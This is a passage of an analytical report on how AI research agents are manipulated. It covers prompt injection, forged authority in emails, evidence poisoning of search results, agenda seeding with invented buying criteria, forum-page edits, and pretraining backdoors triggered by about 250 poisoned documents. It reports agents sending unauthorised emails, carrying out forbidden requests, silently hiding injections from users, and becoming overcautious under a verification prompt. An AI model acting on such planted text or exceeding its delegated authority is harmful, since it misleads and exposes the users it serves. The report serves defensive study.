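| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 has the best score on known attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded in more than three-quarters of its scenarios. Opus 5 does worse on known attacks but better against the trained attacker. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 does better still against the trained attacker, which succeeded in only 7 of 40 scenarios. The two tests are not fully comparable because the known attacks also cover tasks other than coding. But on coding alone, known attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 tries, so the difference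 in tasks does not explain the gap. Against most models from other developers, known attacks succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 tries.

An average success rate of 0.1% could also mean either that every attack works one time in a thousand or that one attack in a thousand works nearly every time. The second is worse for buyers, because a seller who finds that attack can use it on every agent that visits their page. The trained attacker's results are closer to the second pattern. If its successes had been spread evenly, a 9% success rate over 200 attempts would have produced at least one success in each of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker never succeeded in nine of them.

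*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July, so the company trained its own automated attacker through self-play.

### Training, marking and detection

One defence is to train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and to give text from tools no authority. This assumes that the model can track where each sentence came from and that attacks will resemble those used in training.

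Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections. The agents managed email, and the user had asked only for a summary, so they should have sent nothing. Each email came in two versions, one claiming that the assistant already had authority to reply and one without that claim. Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of those without it. SecAlign did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%.

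This result comes from one model, and the developer's instructions in the test allowed it to act when appropriate, which SecAlign's training may not have prepared it for. A second result is more relevant to information quality. On 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything. But when the user asked for a summary with a warning about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. The training seems to have taught the model to ignore such text without mentioning it, so the user would not learn that somebody had tried to manipulate the report.

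A developer can also have the harness mark external text, for example by putting delimiters around each page. This assumes the model respects the marks and an attacker can't imitate them. The format results from Khodayari and colleagues offer some indirect support, since models followed fewer injections when their input included a page's structure. But the marks are still tokens in the same stream, and their effect depends on how the model interprets them.

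Detectors are separate programs that scan incoming text and flag or remove injections. They rely on malicious text looking different from harmless text. Anthropic's detectors reduced the trained attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, although the attacker still broke 18 of the 40 scenarios. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's detectors on their paired emails, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. The test is hard because both versions of each email read like normal office correspondence and contain none of the usual attack phrases. Whether a claim of authority is false depends on what the user has authorised, which a program can't determine from the email alone.

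### Fixing the plan before reading

A different approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits the consequences. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known example, CaMeL. Suppose the buyer gives the agent links to twenty reviews and asks it to find the lightest power station that stores at least one kilowatt-hour, then email the result to the buyer's sister.

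1. A first model, which can plan but never sees untrusted text, receives only the buyer's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program: open each link, extract the product's name, weight and capacity, discard anything below one kilowatt-hour, choose the lightest, and email its name to the sister.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and opens the pages. It stores their text in variables, so the planning model does not read it.
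3. A second model, which has no tools, reads each page and fills in the name, weight and capacity. The seller's hidden command reaches this model and may well fool it. But the model can't open another page or write to anyone, because all it can do is return those three values.
4. The software attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may receive it. The product name carries a record of the review page, while the sister's address came from the buyer.
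5. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against rules that somebody wrote in advance. A rule might allow an email only if the address came from the user. An address from a review page would fail, whatever the page said.

The protection against unwanted actions comes from the software, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the rules often require confirmation, users will get into the habit of clicking yes.

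*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which also labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. It blocks sensitive tool calls when untrusted data has influenced them. The planner can work with a page without reading it, or ask another model a narrow question about it, such as one with a yes-or-no answer.

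Neither guarantee ensures that what the agent reports is true. In the example, the hidden command can make the second model record the seller's 14-kilogram unit as weighing four kilograms. The program then runs as planned and satisfies every rule, and the sister receives the recommendation the seller wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not try to stop an attack whose only effect is to put something in a summary that isn't in the original text. A buyer who mainly wants a recommendation therefore remains exposed to a false one, which is more likely than the harm the guarantees prevent.

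### Attackers who know the defence

Published defences often perform very well against the attacks their designers chose. An adaptive attack is a fairer test, because the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get forbidden content out of a model). These included defences based on training, marking and detection. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

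Anthropic cites the paper in its system card as a warning against fixed benchmarks, and it responds for coding tasks by testing with the trained attacker in the table. That test is only partly adaptive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios but against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1. An attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 itself, with its detectors switched on, might achieve a success rate above 2.05%.

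Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model write emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three independent attempts. The emails made it look as though the user had already approved the action the attacker wanted. The revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised ones, one of which the assistant explicitly identified as a prompt injection. Without further revision, the best emails succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. All these models are now at least a generation old, but the results show that an assistant that resists fixed attacks can still be vulnerable to attacks revised against it.

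CaMeL and FIDES need a different kind of adaptive test because their rules ignore how an attack is worded. An attacker would instead look for mistakes in the rules or for harm that the rules permit. The false weight in the buyer's report is an example of permitted harm, and it doesn't require the attacker to work around the defence.

### Whether agents will always be susceptible

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training and detection will not remove the problem entirely. They borrow from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. They apply the same five questions to an agent's actions.

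Suppose one of the twenty reviews carries a notice, apparently from the site's editors, that the test was faulty and readers should disregard its score. A good research assistant would comply if the notice is genuine, but if a competitor planted it, complying means doing what the attacker wants.

1. Whether the agent should follow a piece of text depends on the circumstances, such as who wrote it and with what authority. It does not depend on whether the text is phrased as an instruction.
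2. Some of those circumstances are beyond what the agent can verify when it has to decide.
3. An attacker can therefore create a false situation that looks the same to the agent as a genuine one, without contradicting anything it has verified.
4. An agent that receives the same information in both situations will act with the same probability in both.
5. So the agent can't become less likely to obey the forged notice without also becoming less likely to obey the genuine one.

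If *q* is the probability that the agent follows the notice, the attack succeeds with probability *q* and the genuine correction fails with probability 1 − *q*, so reducing one risk increases the other by the same amount. An agent that ignores every such notice is safe from forged ones but will keep using scores that the editors have withdrawn. The best value of *q* depends on how common forgeries are and how much harm each mistake does.

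The fourth premise is hard to dispute, and the first is persuasive, since people constantly ask assistants to act on what a letter or a web page says. The argument depends mostly on the third. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish that such a pair of situations always exists. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can check. It might find the correction on the site's own list of corrections, verify a digital signature, or ask the buyer. Each check removes some of the indistinguishable cases, although checks take time and an attacker can turn to claims that no check covers. Their claim that such ambiguity will become more common as agents gain autonomy is a prediction. A human assistant couldn't detect a perfect forgery either, so the argument describes a limit on anyone, human or model, who acts on unverified claims.

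Current agents also make many mistakes that they could avoid despite this limit. When the user asked only for a summary, Llama had enough information to know that it should send nothing, yet it replied to about half the emails that claimed no special authority. In another test, a colleague's message combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. GPT-5.4 carried out the forbidden one in 34% of cases, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to zero and 12%. Experience of what the user normally delegates also helped. After several legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7.0% of requests that went beyond its remit, compared with 29.9% without that history. An attacker who could shape the history, for example by planting memories, might turn this against the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian have therefore shown both a limit that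 no agent can pass and many errors well short of it, which developers can still do much to reduce.

### When the plan has to depend on the reading

If some attacks will always fool the model, the system around it should limit the harm a fooled model can do, as designs like CaMeL aim to. This works well for actions. For example, a research agent that can only read public pages and write a report can't email the buyer's documents to anyone, even if an injection takes it over completely.

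Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that cutting an agent off from external content would also stop it acting on true claims, such as an email stating that a manager has approved a refund. This only partly applies to CaMeL, because its program can contain conditions. A plan written in advance could have the agent check for an approval and then follow one of two paths. But the user or the planning model has to foresee that the approval matters, and a rule may still require confirmation because the claim came from an untrusted email.

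Research is difficult to plan in advance. As Luo and colleagues describe, a deep research agent decides what to search for next based on what it has already read, so retrieved content can steer the rest of the investigation. If the fifth review mentions that a battery overheated, the agent ought to look for safety recalls, even though nobody planned that search when the buyer made the request. A program written in advance would record only the weight and capacity. The report would be secure against hijacking, but it would leave out the possible safety problem, which matters most to the buyer.

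A developer could let the planning model read the review and revise its plan, but then the seller's text reaches the planner and the guarantee no longer holds. In a compromise in the style of FIDES, a separate model would answer a fixed question about each page, such as whether it reports a safety fault. The agent would search for recalls whenever the answer is yes. The attacker can then influence only one answer per page, but that may be enough to hide the overheating, and the developer has to think of the question in advance.

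A seller who wants a research agent to recommend a product needs to control only the agent's conclusion, not its plan. Luo and colleagues ran 3,520 simulated research tasks in which an attacker tried to get a product recommended. Prompt injections had almost no effect on the recommendations, but pages that gave the agent no instructions and only supplied a misleading basis for comparison made the attacker's product the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports.

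## Misleading evidence that contains no instructions

Evidence poisoning means planting or editing content to lead an agent to the conclusion the attacker wants, without giving the agent any instructions. For example, a seller might publish pages that make a particular power station look like the best choice.

Defences against prompt injection mostly fail to stop misleading evidence that contains no instructions. Training a model to ignore commands in web text does not help when the text contains none, and a detector that looks for commands will treat a misleading product review as an ordinary one. CaMeL's rules restrict the agent's actions but do not affect which product it prefers. A developer also cannot train the agent to disregard the content of reviews, because the buyer asked it to read them.

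Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, directly compared instructions with evidence. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the top search results with pages that promoted a chosen product or service. The models recommended that product or service in 0.3% of cases when a page contained hidden instructions, 24.8% when three apparently unrelated sources agreed with one another, and 37.2% when a review and a forum post cited an official-looking source. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash with two kinds of text hidden in the same parts of a page. The model endorsed the product in 2.3% of cases when the text was a command and 18.2% when it read like a finding.

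### Four stages of a research run

Luo and colleagues divide a deep research agent's work into four stages, and an outsider can influence each of them.

| Stage | What the agent does for the buyer | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Searches for reviews and opens some of them | Which pages exist, what an existing forum thread contains, and sometimes a paid or hijacked place in the results |
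| Planning | Decides what to look up next | The topics and product qualities that seem worth a further search |
| Weighing evidence | Decides what to believe when pages disagree | How authoritative a claim looks and how many sources seem to share it |
| Writing | Turns its notes into a report with citations | Which claims appear, now with a citation attached |

The outsider never touches the report itself, but the planted claim comes with a working link to a page that fully supports it, so it would pass the citation checks that catch many honest errors. Luo and colleagues call this citation laundering. A website can also show one version of a page to agents and another to people, so a buyer who follows the link would find nothing wrong. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues surveyed specifically examined this tactic.

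### Forum pages that agents keep using

An outsider who publishes a new page still has to get it into the search results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied an attack they named WARP, which avoids this problem by adding a few words to a page that agents already use.

Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and local restaurants, to three open-source research agents. User-written pages, mostly on Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved. The same pages kept appearing however the question was worded, and one agent retrieved the same video for 11 different questions comparing products. The researchers then simulated an edit to the most frequently retrieved of these pages on each topic, adding about 13 words promoting something that doesn't exist. One example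 was a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. The researchers changed only what the agents received, so no false text was published on the real web.

The agents received the edited text in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system. Of all reports, 34% to 61% cited the page and 22% to 37% named the invented item. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. But in the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that named the item when the agent had received the edited page. Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* describes this range correctly.

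The agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and saw only short extracts from search results. But the attack also worked when Zhang and colleagues edited three pages per topic and supplied whole Reddit threads. In that test, 18% to 31% of reports named the invented item, even though the planted text was less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

Commercial agents differ widely in their exposure to pages written by users, which made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in those of OpenAI's agent on the same questions. These figures are minimums because an agent may also read pages that it doesn't cite.

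Excluding such pages blocks the attack. In a test on one of the agents, it lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score reflects the loss of first-hand experience. For a power station, forum posts may be the only place where owners describe how well the battery works after two years. A filter for unnatural text was worse than no filter, because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments and the filter would have removed the real ones first.

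### Steering the next search

A false page can do more damage if it changes what the agent investigates. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added up to five coordinated false documents to the material available to GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, for each of 25 questions. One question asked about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents claimed that the mainstream approach had failed and an obscure alternative was taking over, and the agent added the alternative to its research tasks. Searches on that subject were then more likely to return more planted documents.

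Each report's score was the share of its claims that matched the planted ones, with claims about causes or about how to see the whole subject given more weight than isolated facts. The researchers chose the weights themselves. When five documents with planted claims appeared alongside real web pages, the average score was 26.4%.

To find out whether the damage came from the agent's plan or from the number of false documents, they combined plans from some runs with planted documents from others. When the agent followed a plan made after exposure to one false document, the score was 14.1% whether its searches could find one false document or five. When it followed a plan made after exposure to all five, the score was 22.8% if its searches could find only one and 29.5% if they could find all five. The questions the agent asked therefore mattered more than the number of false documents its searches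 could find.

The planted story remained after more rounds of research. It appeared as an obvious slant in reports from shallow runs, but reports from deeper runs stated more of it as plain fact, which a reader is less likely to question.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect by repeating the user's original question to the agent whenever it planned further work. On ten questions, the score fell from 38.5% to 18.3%, and the reports improved on a standard measure of quality. The agent could still read the planted documents, but they had less influence on where it went next.

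### One unreliable page, or several that agree

An agent that searches sensibly still has to decide what to believe. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable website to real search results in 300 tests. The risks included misinformation, disguised advertising and prompt injection. Across 17 models, the share of tests in which the unwanted content affected the answer ranged from 4.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing its own searches) to 90.5% (GPT-4.1-mini, given a fixed set of results). Misinformation was the most dangerous risk. When GPT-5 chose its own searches, it resisted every prompt injection but remained vulnerable to the other risks.

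Dong and colleagues kept only tests that had already fooled a small model, so these rates are not estimates for a typical bad website. The comparisons between set-ups are more informative. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 90.5% to 57.4% when it worked as a deep research agent, largely because it made more searches. Warning the agents about unreliable sites helped little. A separate filter, also running GPT-4.1-mini, roughly halved the rate, although it caught only 44% of the bad sites. When answering questions, the model relied on some bad sources that it could recognise when checking sources was its only task.

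The unreliable site did not make the agents' answers look worse. When agents chose their own searches, a model rated the apparent helpfulness of their answers at an average of 92.2 out of 100 with the site present and 91.4 without it.

False claims are more effective when several sources agree. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's endorsement rate for the product rose from 39% with one official-looking source to 55% with two different sources and 77% with three. Repeating the same source did not raise the rate. Three independent tests of a battery are better evidence than one, but the agent treated three pages from the same attacker as if they were independent.

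In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how convincing the evidence looked while keeping the false claim the same. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, has 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones at each of three levels. At the lowest level, a page asserts that an invented brand is good. At the middle level, the claim sits inside a natural-looking guide or review. At the highest, it comes with ratings, certificates and reports that seem to confirm one another. The table shows how often agents that had seen the planted material endorsed the brand, with an ordinary prompt and with one that urged caution.

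| Model | Bare claim | Claim in a natural context | Apparent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% → 25.0% | 45.2% → 24.6% | 31.7% → 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% → 18.8% | 37.7% → 30.6% | 43.8% → 37.5% |
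| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 63.8% → 51.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% |

An endorsement here includes weak praise such as "worth considering", so the rates would be lower if only a top recommendation counted.

The cautious prompt made agents more likely to look for and open independent evidence about the brand, from about 2% of runs to 17%. They did so equally often at all three levels, but the checks protected them less at higher levels, with endorsements rising from 28.6% at the lowest to 38.6% at the highest. An agent checked after already accepting the brand in only 23 of the runs with the cautious prompt, so it is hard to say how often checking changed its mind.

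Letting the models reason before answering helped more reliably, lowering endorsements by 9 to 20 percentage points in the two models that Bi, Wang and colleagues tested this way. The cautious prompt made the models process about a quarter more text and made all ten models' answers slightly less useful.

Resistance to misleading evidence in one test doesn't reliably predict resistance in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed nothing in the main tests by Chen and colleagues, while the later Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed up to half of the best-supported fake brands in HAE-GEO. The tests differ in their questions, planted pages and scoring, so they don't show that the newer model is worse. Sonnet 4.6 was also suspicious of real software. When asked ten times about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program, it wrongly rejected the program or its add-ons eight times, even though no attack was under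 way. GPT-5.4-mini handled all ten requests well, but it recommended every fake add-on for which Chen and colleagues planted evidence.

### An invented buying criterion

In all these experiments, the outsider promoted a claim or a product. Luo and colleagues tested whether an outsider could do better by changing what the agent compares, an attack they call agenda seeding. One of their test products was the portable power station.

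They built a small artificial web covering 20 product categories, each with five invented products that had fixed scores on four ordinary buying criteria. One product led on three of the criteria and was the correct answer, while the attacker's product ranked third. Because the products were fictitious, a language model couldn't have learned in training which was best. Another language model wrote 18 honest pages about each category, including reviews, buying guides and forum threads. In a sparse version, the category under test had only six honest pages, as an obscure product might.

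The research agent made three initial searches, took notes, planned further searches for two more rounds, and wrote a report of 300 to 500 words with a full ranking and a top pick. In each attack, the outsider controlled three pages on three websites and didn't know what the agent would search for.

- In the promotion attack, the pages called the attacker's product the best overall.
- In the injection attack, the same pages also carried a sentence telling AI assistants to put the product first.
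- In agenda seeding, a buying guide agreed with the honest reviews about the leading products but introduced an invented measure of quality that reviewers had supposedly overlooked. The two other pages discussed the measure and reported that the attacker's product did best on it.

The invented measure for power stations was the "Transient Load Stability Index". The table pools results for three models, with 100 runs in each cell.

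| Attack | Full web: attacker's product first | Full web: best product first | Sparse web: attacker's product first | Sparse web: best product first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Promotion | 0% | 98% | 6% | 93% |
| Promotion plus injection | 5% | 94% | 1% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 80% | 28% | 64% |

Promotion failed even though the agents read the attacker's pages in every run and nearly always cited them. Most other pages contradicted the attacker's claim about which product was best, and the agents sided with the majority. None of the other pages discussed the invented measure, so nothing contradicted it, and it appeared in at least 96% of the reports.

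The models differed most in how they used the invented measure. Qwen3.8-Flash ranked the attacker's product first in 22.5% of runs on the full web and 47.5% on the sparse web. Kimi-K3 did so in 30% of runs on both, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 2.5% and 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the measure in every report, but the measure seldom determined its ranking. All three models resisted ordinary promotion about equally well, so spotting an advertisement seems to be a different skill from judging whether a criterion should count.

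The agents searched for the measure by name in 72% of runs on the full web and 88% on the sparse one, so the attack steered their planning. But the attack didn't depend on this steering, since 82% of runs on the sparse web found the pages about the measure in the first round, before the agent had planned any further searches. When Qwen and DeepSeek were restricted to a single round on the full web, the attack's success rate fell from 12.5% to 6.2%, but the experiment was too small to show that the difference was real.

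### Four defences against agenda seeding

Luo and colleagues tested four defences, mainly on Qwen and DeepSeek. The table pools those two models across both webs.

| Defence | Under attack: attacker's product first | Under attack: best product first | No attack: best product first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Injection detector | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Filter on follow-up searches | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
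| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

The injection detector flagged every page that contained an injection and no honest pages. It missed all the agenda-seeding pages because they contained no instructions. It also increased the text processed per run by about 69%.

The filter discarded follow-up searches whose wording was too far from the buyer's question. It reduced the share of runs that searched for the invented measure from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the attacker's product came first as often as before. A search about a power station's stability looks much like any other sensible follow-up, and many runs had already found the pages. Luo and colleagues modelled the filter on the defence in *FORGE*, but that defence discards nothing. It restates the user's question while the agent plans, so the filter's failure does not show whether the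 original defence would fail. Restating the question might not help much, though, against a criterion that seems so relevant to it.

The verification prompt told the agent to cross-check its sources, to distrust measures that only a few sources reported, and to conclude only what several independent sources confirmed. The prompt more than halved the attacker's success rate, and for Kimi-K3 on the full web reduced it from 30% to zero. But the agents often became too cautious to answer, naming no top pick in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% with one. DeepSeek chose the best product in only 76.2% of runs without an attack.

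Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an attacker targets 100 requests out of 1,000. At the measured rates, agents without the prompt would pick the best product 973 times and the attacker's 20 times. With the prompt, they would pick the best product 842 times and the attacker's about nine times. Buyers would lose 131 good recommendations to avoid 11 bad ones. In most of those 131 cases, the report would contain no recommendation, which is a nuisance for someone buying a power station. For a medical question, declining to answer may be much better than giving the attacker's answer.

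Provenance tagging, which Luo and colleagues designed themselves, records what led the agent to each page. If the agent searches for a named concept that only one website has mentioned, the software labels the resulting pages as depending on that website. It then instructs the agent not to let criteria supported only by such pages decide the conclusion. The reasoning is sound, because every page found by searching for the invented index will mention it, whether or not the page is independent evidence that the index matters.

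This defence did not reduce accuracy, and it lowered the attacker's success rate from 20.0% to 15.0%. Its effect was limited because only 21.2% of attacked runs triggered a tag. An attacker who knew about the defence could mention the measure on a second website, so that it no longer seemed to come from one source. Against this attack, tagging lowered the success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Counting websites is a weak test of independence because one person can own several. Luo and colleagues suggest looking at links between publishers, a page's history and when a claim first appeared.

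The experiment shows that agenda seeding can work, but not how often it would succeed against a real product. The artificial web was tiny, the search engine was simple, and the models ran with reasoning turned off. Reasoning lowered endorsements in HAE-GEO, so it might lower these rates too.

### Planted pages on the real web

A single false web page can change what commercial chatbots tell people. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (February 2026), the BBC's Thomas Germain described spending 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that falsely named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

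Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out the main limitation, which is that practically nobody searches for this subject. With no competing pages, one false page is the only evidence, whereas a claim about the best portable power station would have to compete with hundreds of reviews.

A Chinese television investigation in March 2026 more closely resembled the buyer's situation. Bi, Wang and colleagues recount that the programme invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices for a health bracelet, although many real competitors exist. The demonstration doesn't give a success rate.

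Sellers have been trying this too. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised the attack as one they were already facing and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the attack with 460 questions adapted from such forums, and 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

Much of the commercial activity is open and legal. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing web content so that AI systems will find, use and cite it, much as search engine optimisation aims for a high search ranking. Luo and colleagues cite the work that introduced the term, which reported that GEO could raise a source's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain mentions a study of requests for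 the best product of a given kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

How much this affects recommendations is disputed. Marketers report higher profits for their clients, but Zhang and colleagues describe that evidence as anecdotes and case studies, and the marketers have a service to sell. Visibility is also a poor measure of influence. In the agenda-seeding experiment, agents cited the promotional pages in at least 98% of runs but chose the promoted product in 6% or fewer. However, *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) reports that existing safeguards are largely ineffective against optimised pages that carry false information. It also offers a simple defence that helps considerably with little loss of usefulness.

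The evidence on state-linked networks is thinner. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2025 Wired report that chatbots were passing on sanctioned Russian propaganda. A chatbot that cites a propaganda site exposes its user to it, but the citation alone doesn't show that anyone wrote the page with AI systems in mind, or that the answer would have been different without it. If few other outlets have covered an obscure claim, a chatbot may cite the propaganda site because it found nothing else, as happened with the hot dogs. Testing whether the network's pages changed the answer would require asking the same question with and without them.

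### No full test of a commercial research agent

None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues surveyed tested poisoning on a commercial deep research product all the way from planting a page to reading the final report. Nineteen used simulated or offline collections of pages. The journalists' demonstrations reached commercial chatbots but included no comparison that would show how often the method works.

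Researchers have a good reason not to test a company's product with false pages. The company's servers do the searching, so an outsider would have to put the pages on the real web, where other people and their agents would read them. Luo and colleagues propose that companies let researchers test a copy of the product on a controlled copy of the web.

Until that happens, nobody can calculate how often planted evidence changes the recommendation a buyer receives. That depends on how often someone plants evidence about the product, how often the agent finds it, and how often the evidence then changes the agent's conclusion. If these shares were 10%, 50% and 30%, then 1.5% of reports would be wrong for this reason. If sellers planted evidence about half of all products, the figure would be 7.5%. The laboratory studies mostly measure the last share, and several guarantee that the agent finds the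 page.

Only nine of the survey's 34 studies involve the planning stage, and only three consider an attacker who edits an existing page, although WARP and agenda seeding suggest that both deserve attention. Only 14 evaluate any defence, and hardly any of those test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Sellers have always tried to influence buyers, and not every attempt to influence an agent is an attack. Suppose a power-station company does one of the following:

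1. It publishes correct weights and capacities in a layout that agents can read easily.
2. It argues under its own name that buyers should care about noise, which reviewers rarely measure, and publishes sound test results in which its unit is the quietest.
3. It ranks its own unit first in a list of the ten best power stations on the company blog.
4. Its staff praise the unit on a forum while posing as customers, and everything they write about the unit is true.
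5. It invents a measure of quality and sets up three apparently independent websites to report that its unit leads on it.

A better test than truth is whether a reasonable reader would give the evidence the same weight after learning who wrote it and how they knew. The specifications and the argument about noise pass because the company has hidden nothing, while the fake customers and the three websites fail. Truth alone is not enough, since the forum posts describe the unit accurately and still deceive. Nor is evidence misleading just because it changes the buyer's criteria. The argument about noise does this as much as the invented measure, and it may help buyers.

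The blog post doesn't mislead a person who reads it, because anyone can see whose blog it is. Germain makes this point about search engines, which send people to the page where they can notice the bias. But if an agent reports that the unit "ranked first among ten" without mentioning who did the ranking, the agent misleads the buyer, even though the company was open about its interest.

This test catches deception about sources, but content can mislead an agent in other ways. Luo and colleagues describe a study in which true but irrelevant evidence lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. If a company published accurate results for last year's model under its own name, an agent might still attribute them to this year's model.

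An agent shouldn't distrust every source it can't identify. An anonymous owner who posts that a battery overheated may be the only person to have mentioned the problem. A prompt that requires several independent sources would lead the agent to discount this post, just as it would discount an invented measure. The post could also be a competitor's lie. If the agent describes it as one owner's unconfirmed account, the buyer still gets the warning and can check for recalls before deciding.

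## Corrupted training data, memory and tools

A planted web page affects a report only if the agent reads it during that run. An outsider gains longer-lasting influence by corrupting something the agent relies on in every run, such as its model, memory or tools. The buyer's agent could then favour one seller's power station even if every review it opens is honest.

| What the outsider corrupts | How long the effect can last | Who is exposed |
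|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, the mass of text a model first learns from | Until the developer trains a new model without the planted text, unless later training removes the effect | Users of every product built on the model |
| Fine-tuning data and human feedback, which turn the model into an assistant | Until the developer retrains from an earlier, clean version | Users of that version |
| An agent's stored memory | Until someone deletes the entry and any copies | One user, or a team that shares the memory |
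| A tool or subagent | Until someone repairs or replaces it | Everyone whose agent uses it |

Corrupted training data can also give a model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its context. A backdoor affects fewer requests than a general bias, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find the backdoor in ordinary tests.

### Poisoned documents in pretraining

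Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, larger models looked harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data to try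 to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but the larger model's extra clean text did not protect it. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

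Gibberish is a narrow test, because it is easy to learn and a user would notice it immediately. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that produces an assistant. In another experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could change which power station an agent recommends.

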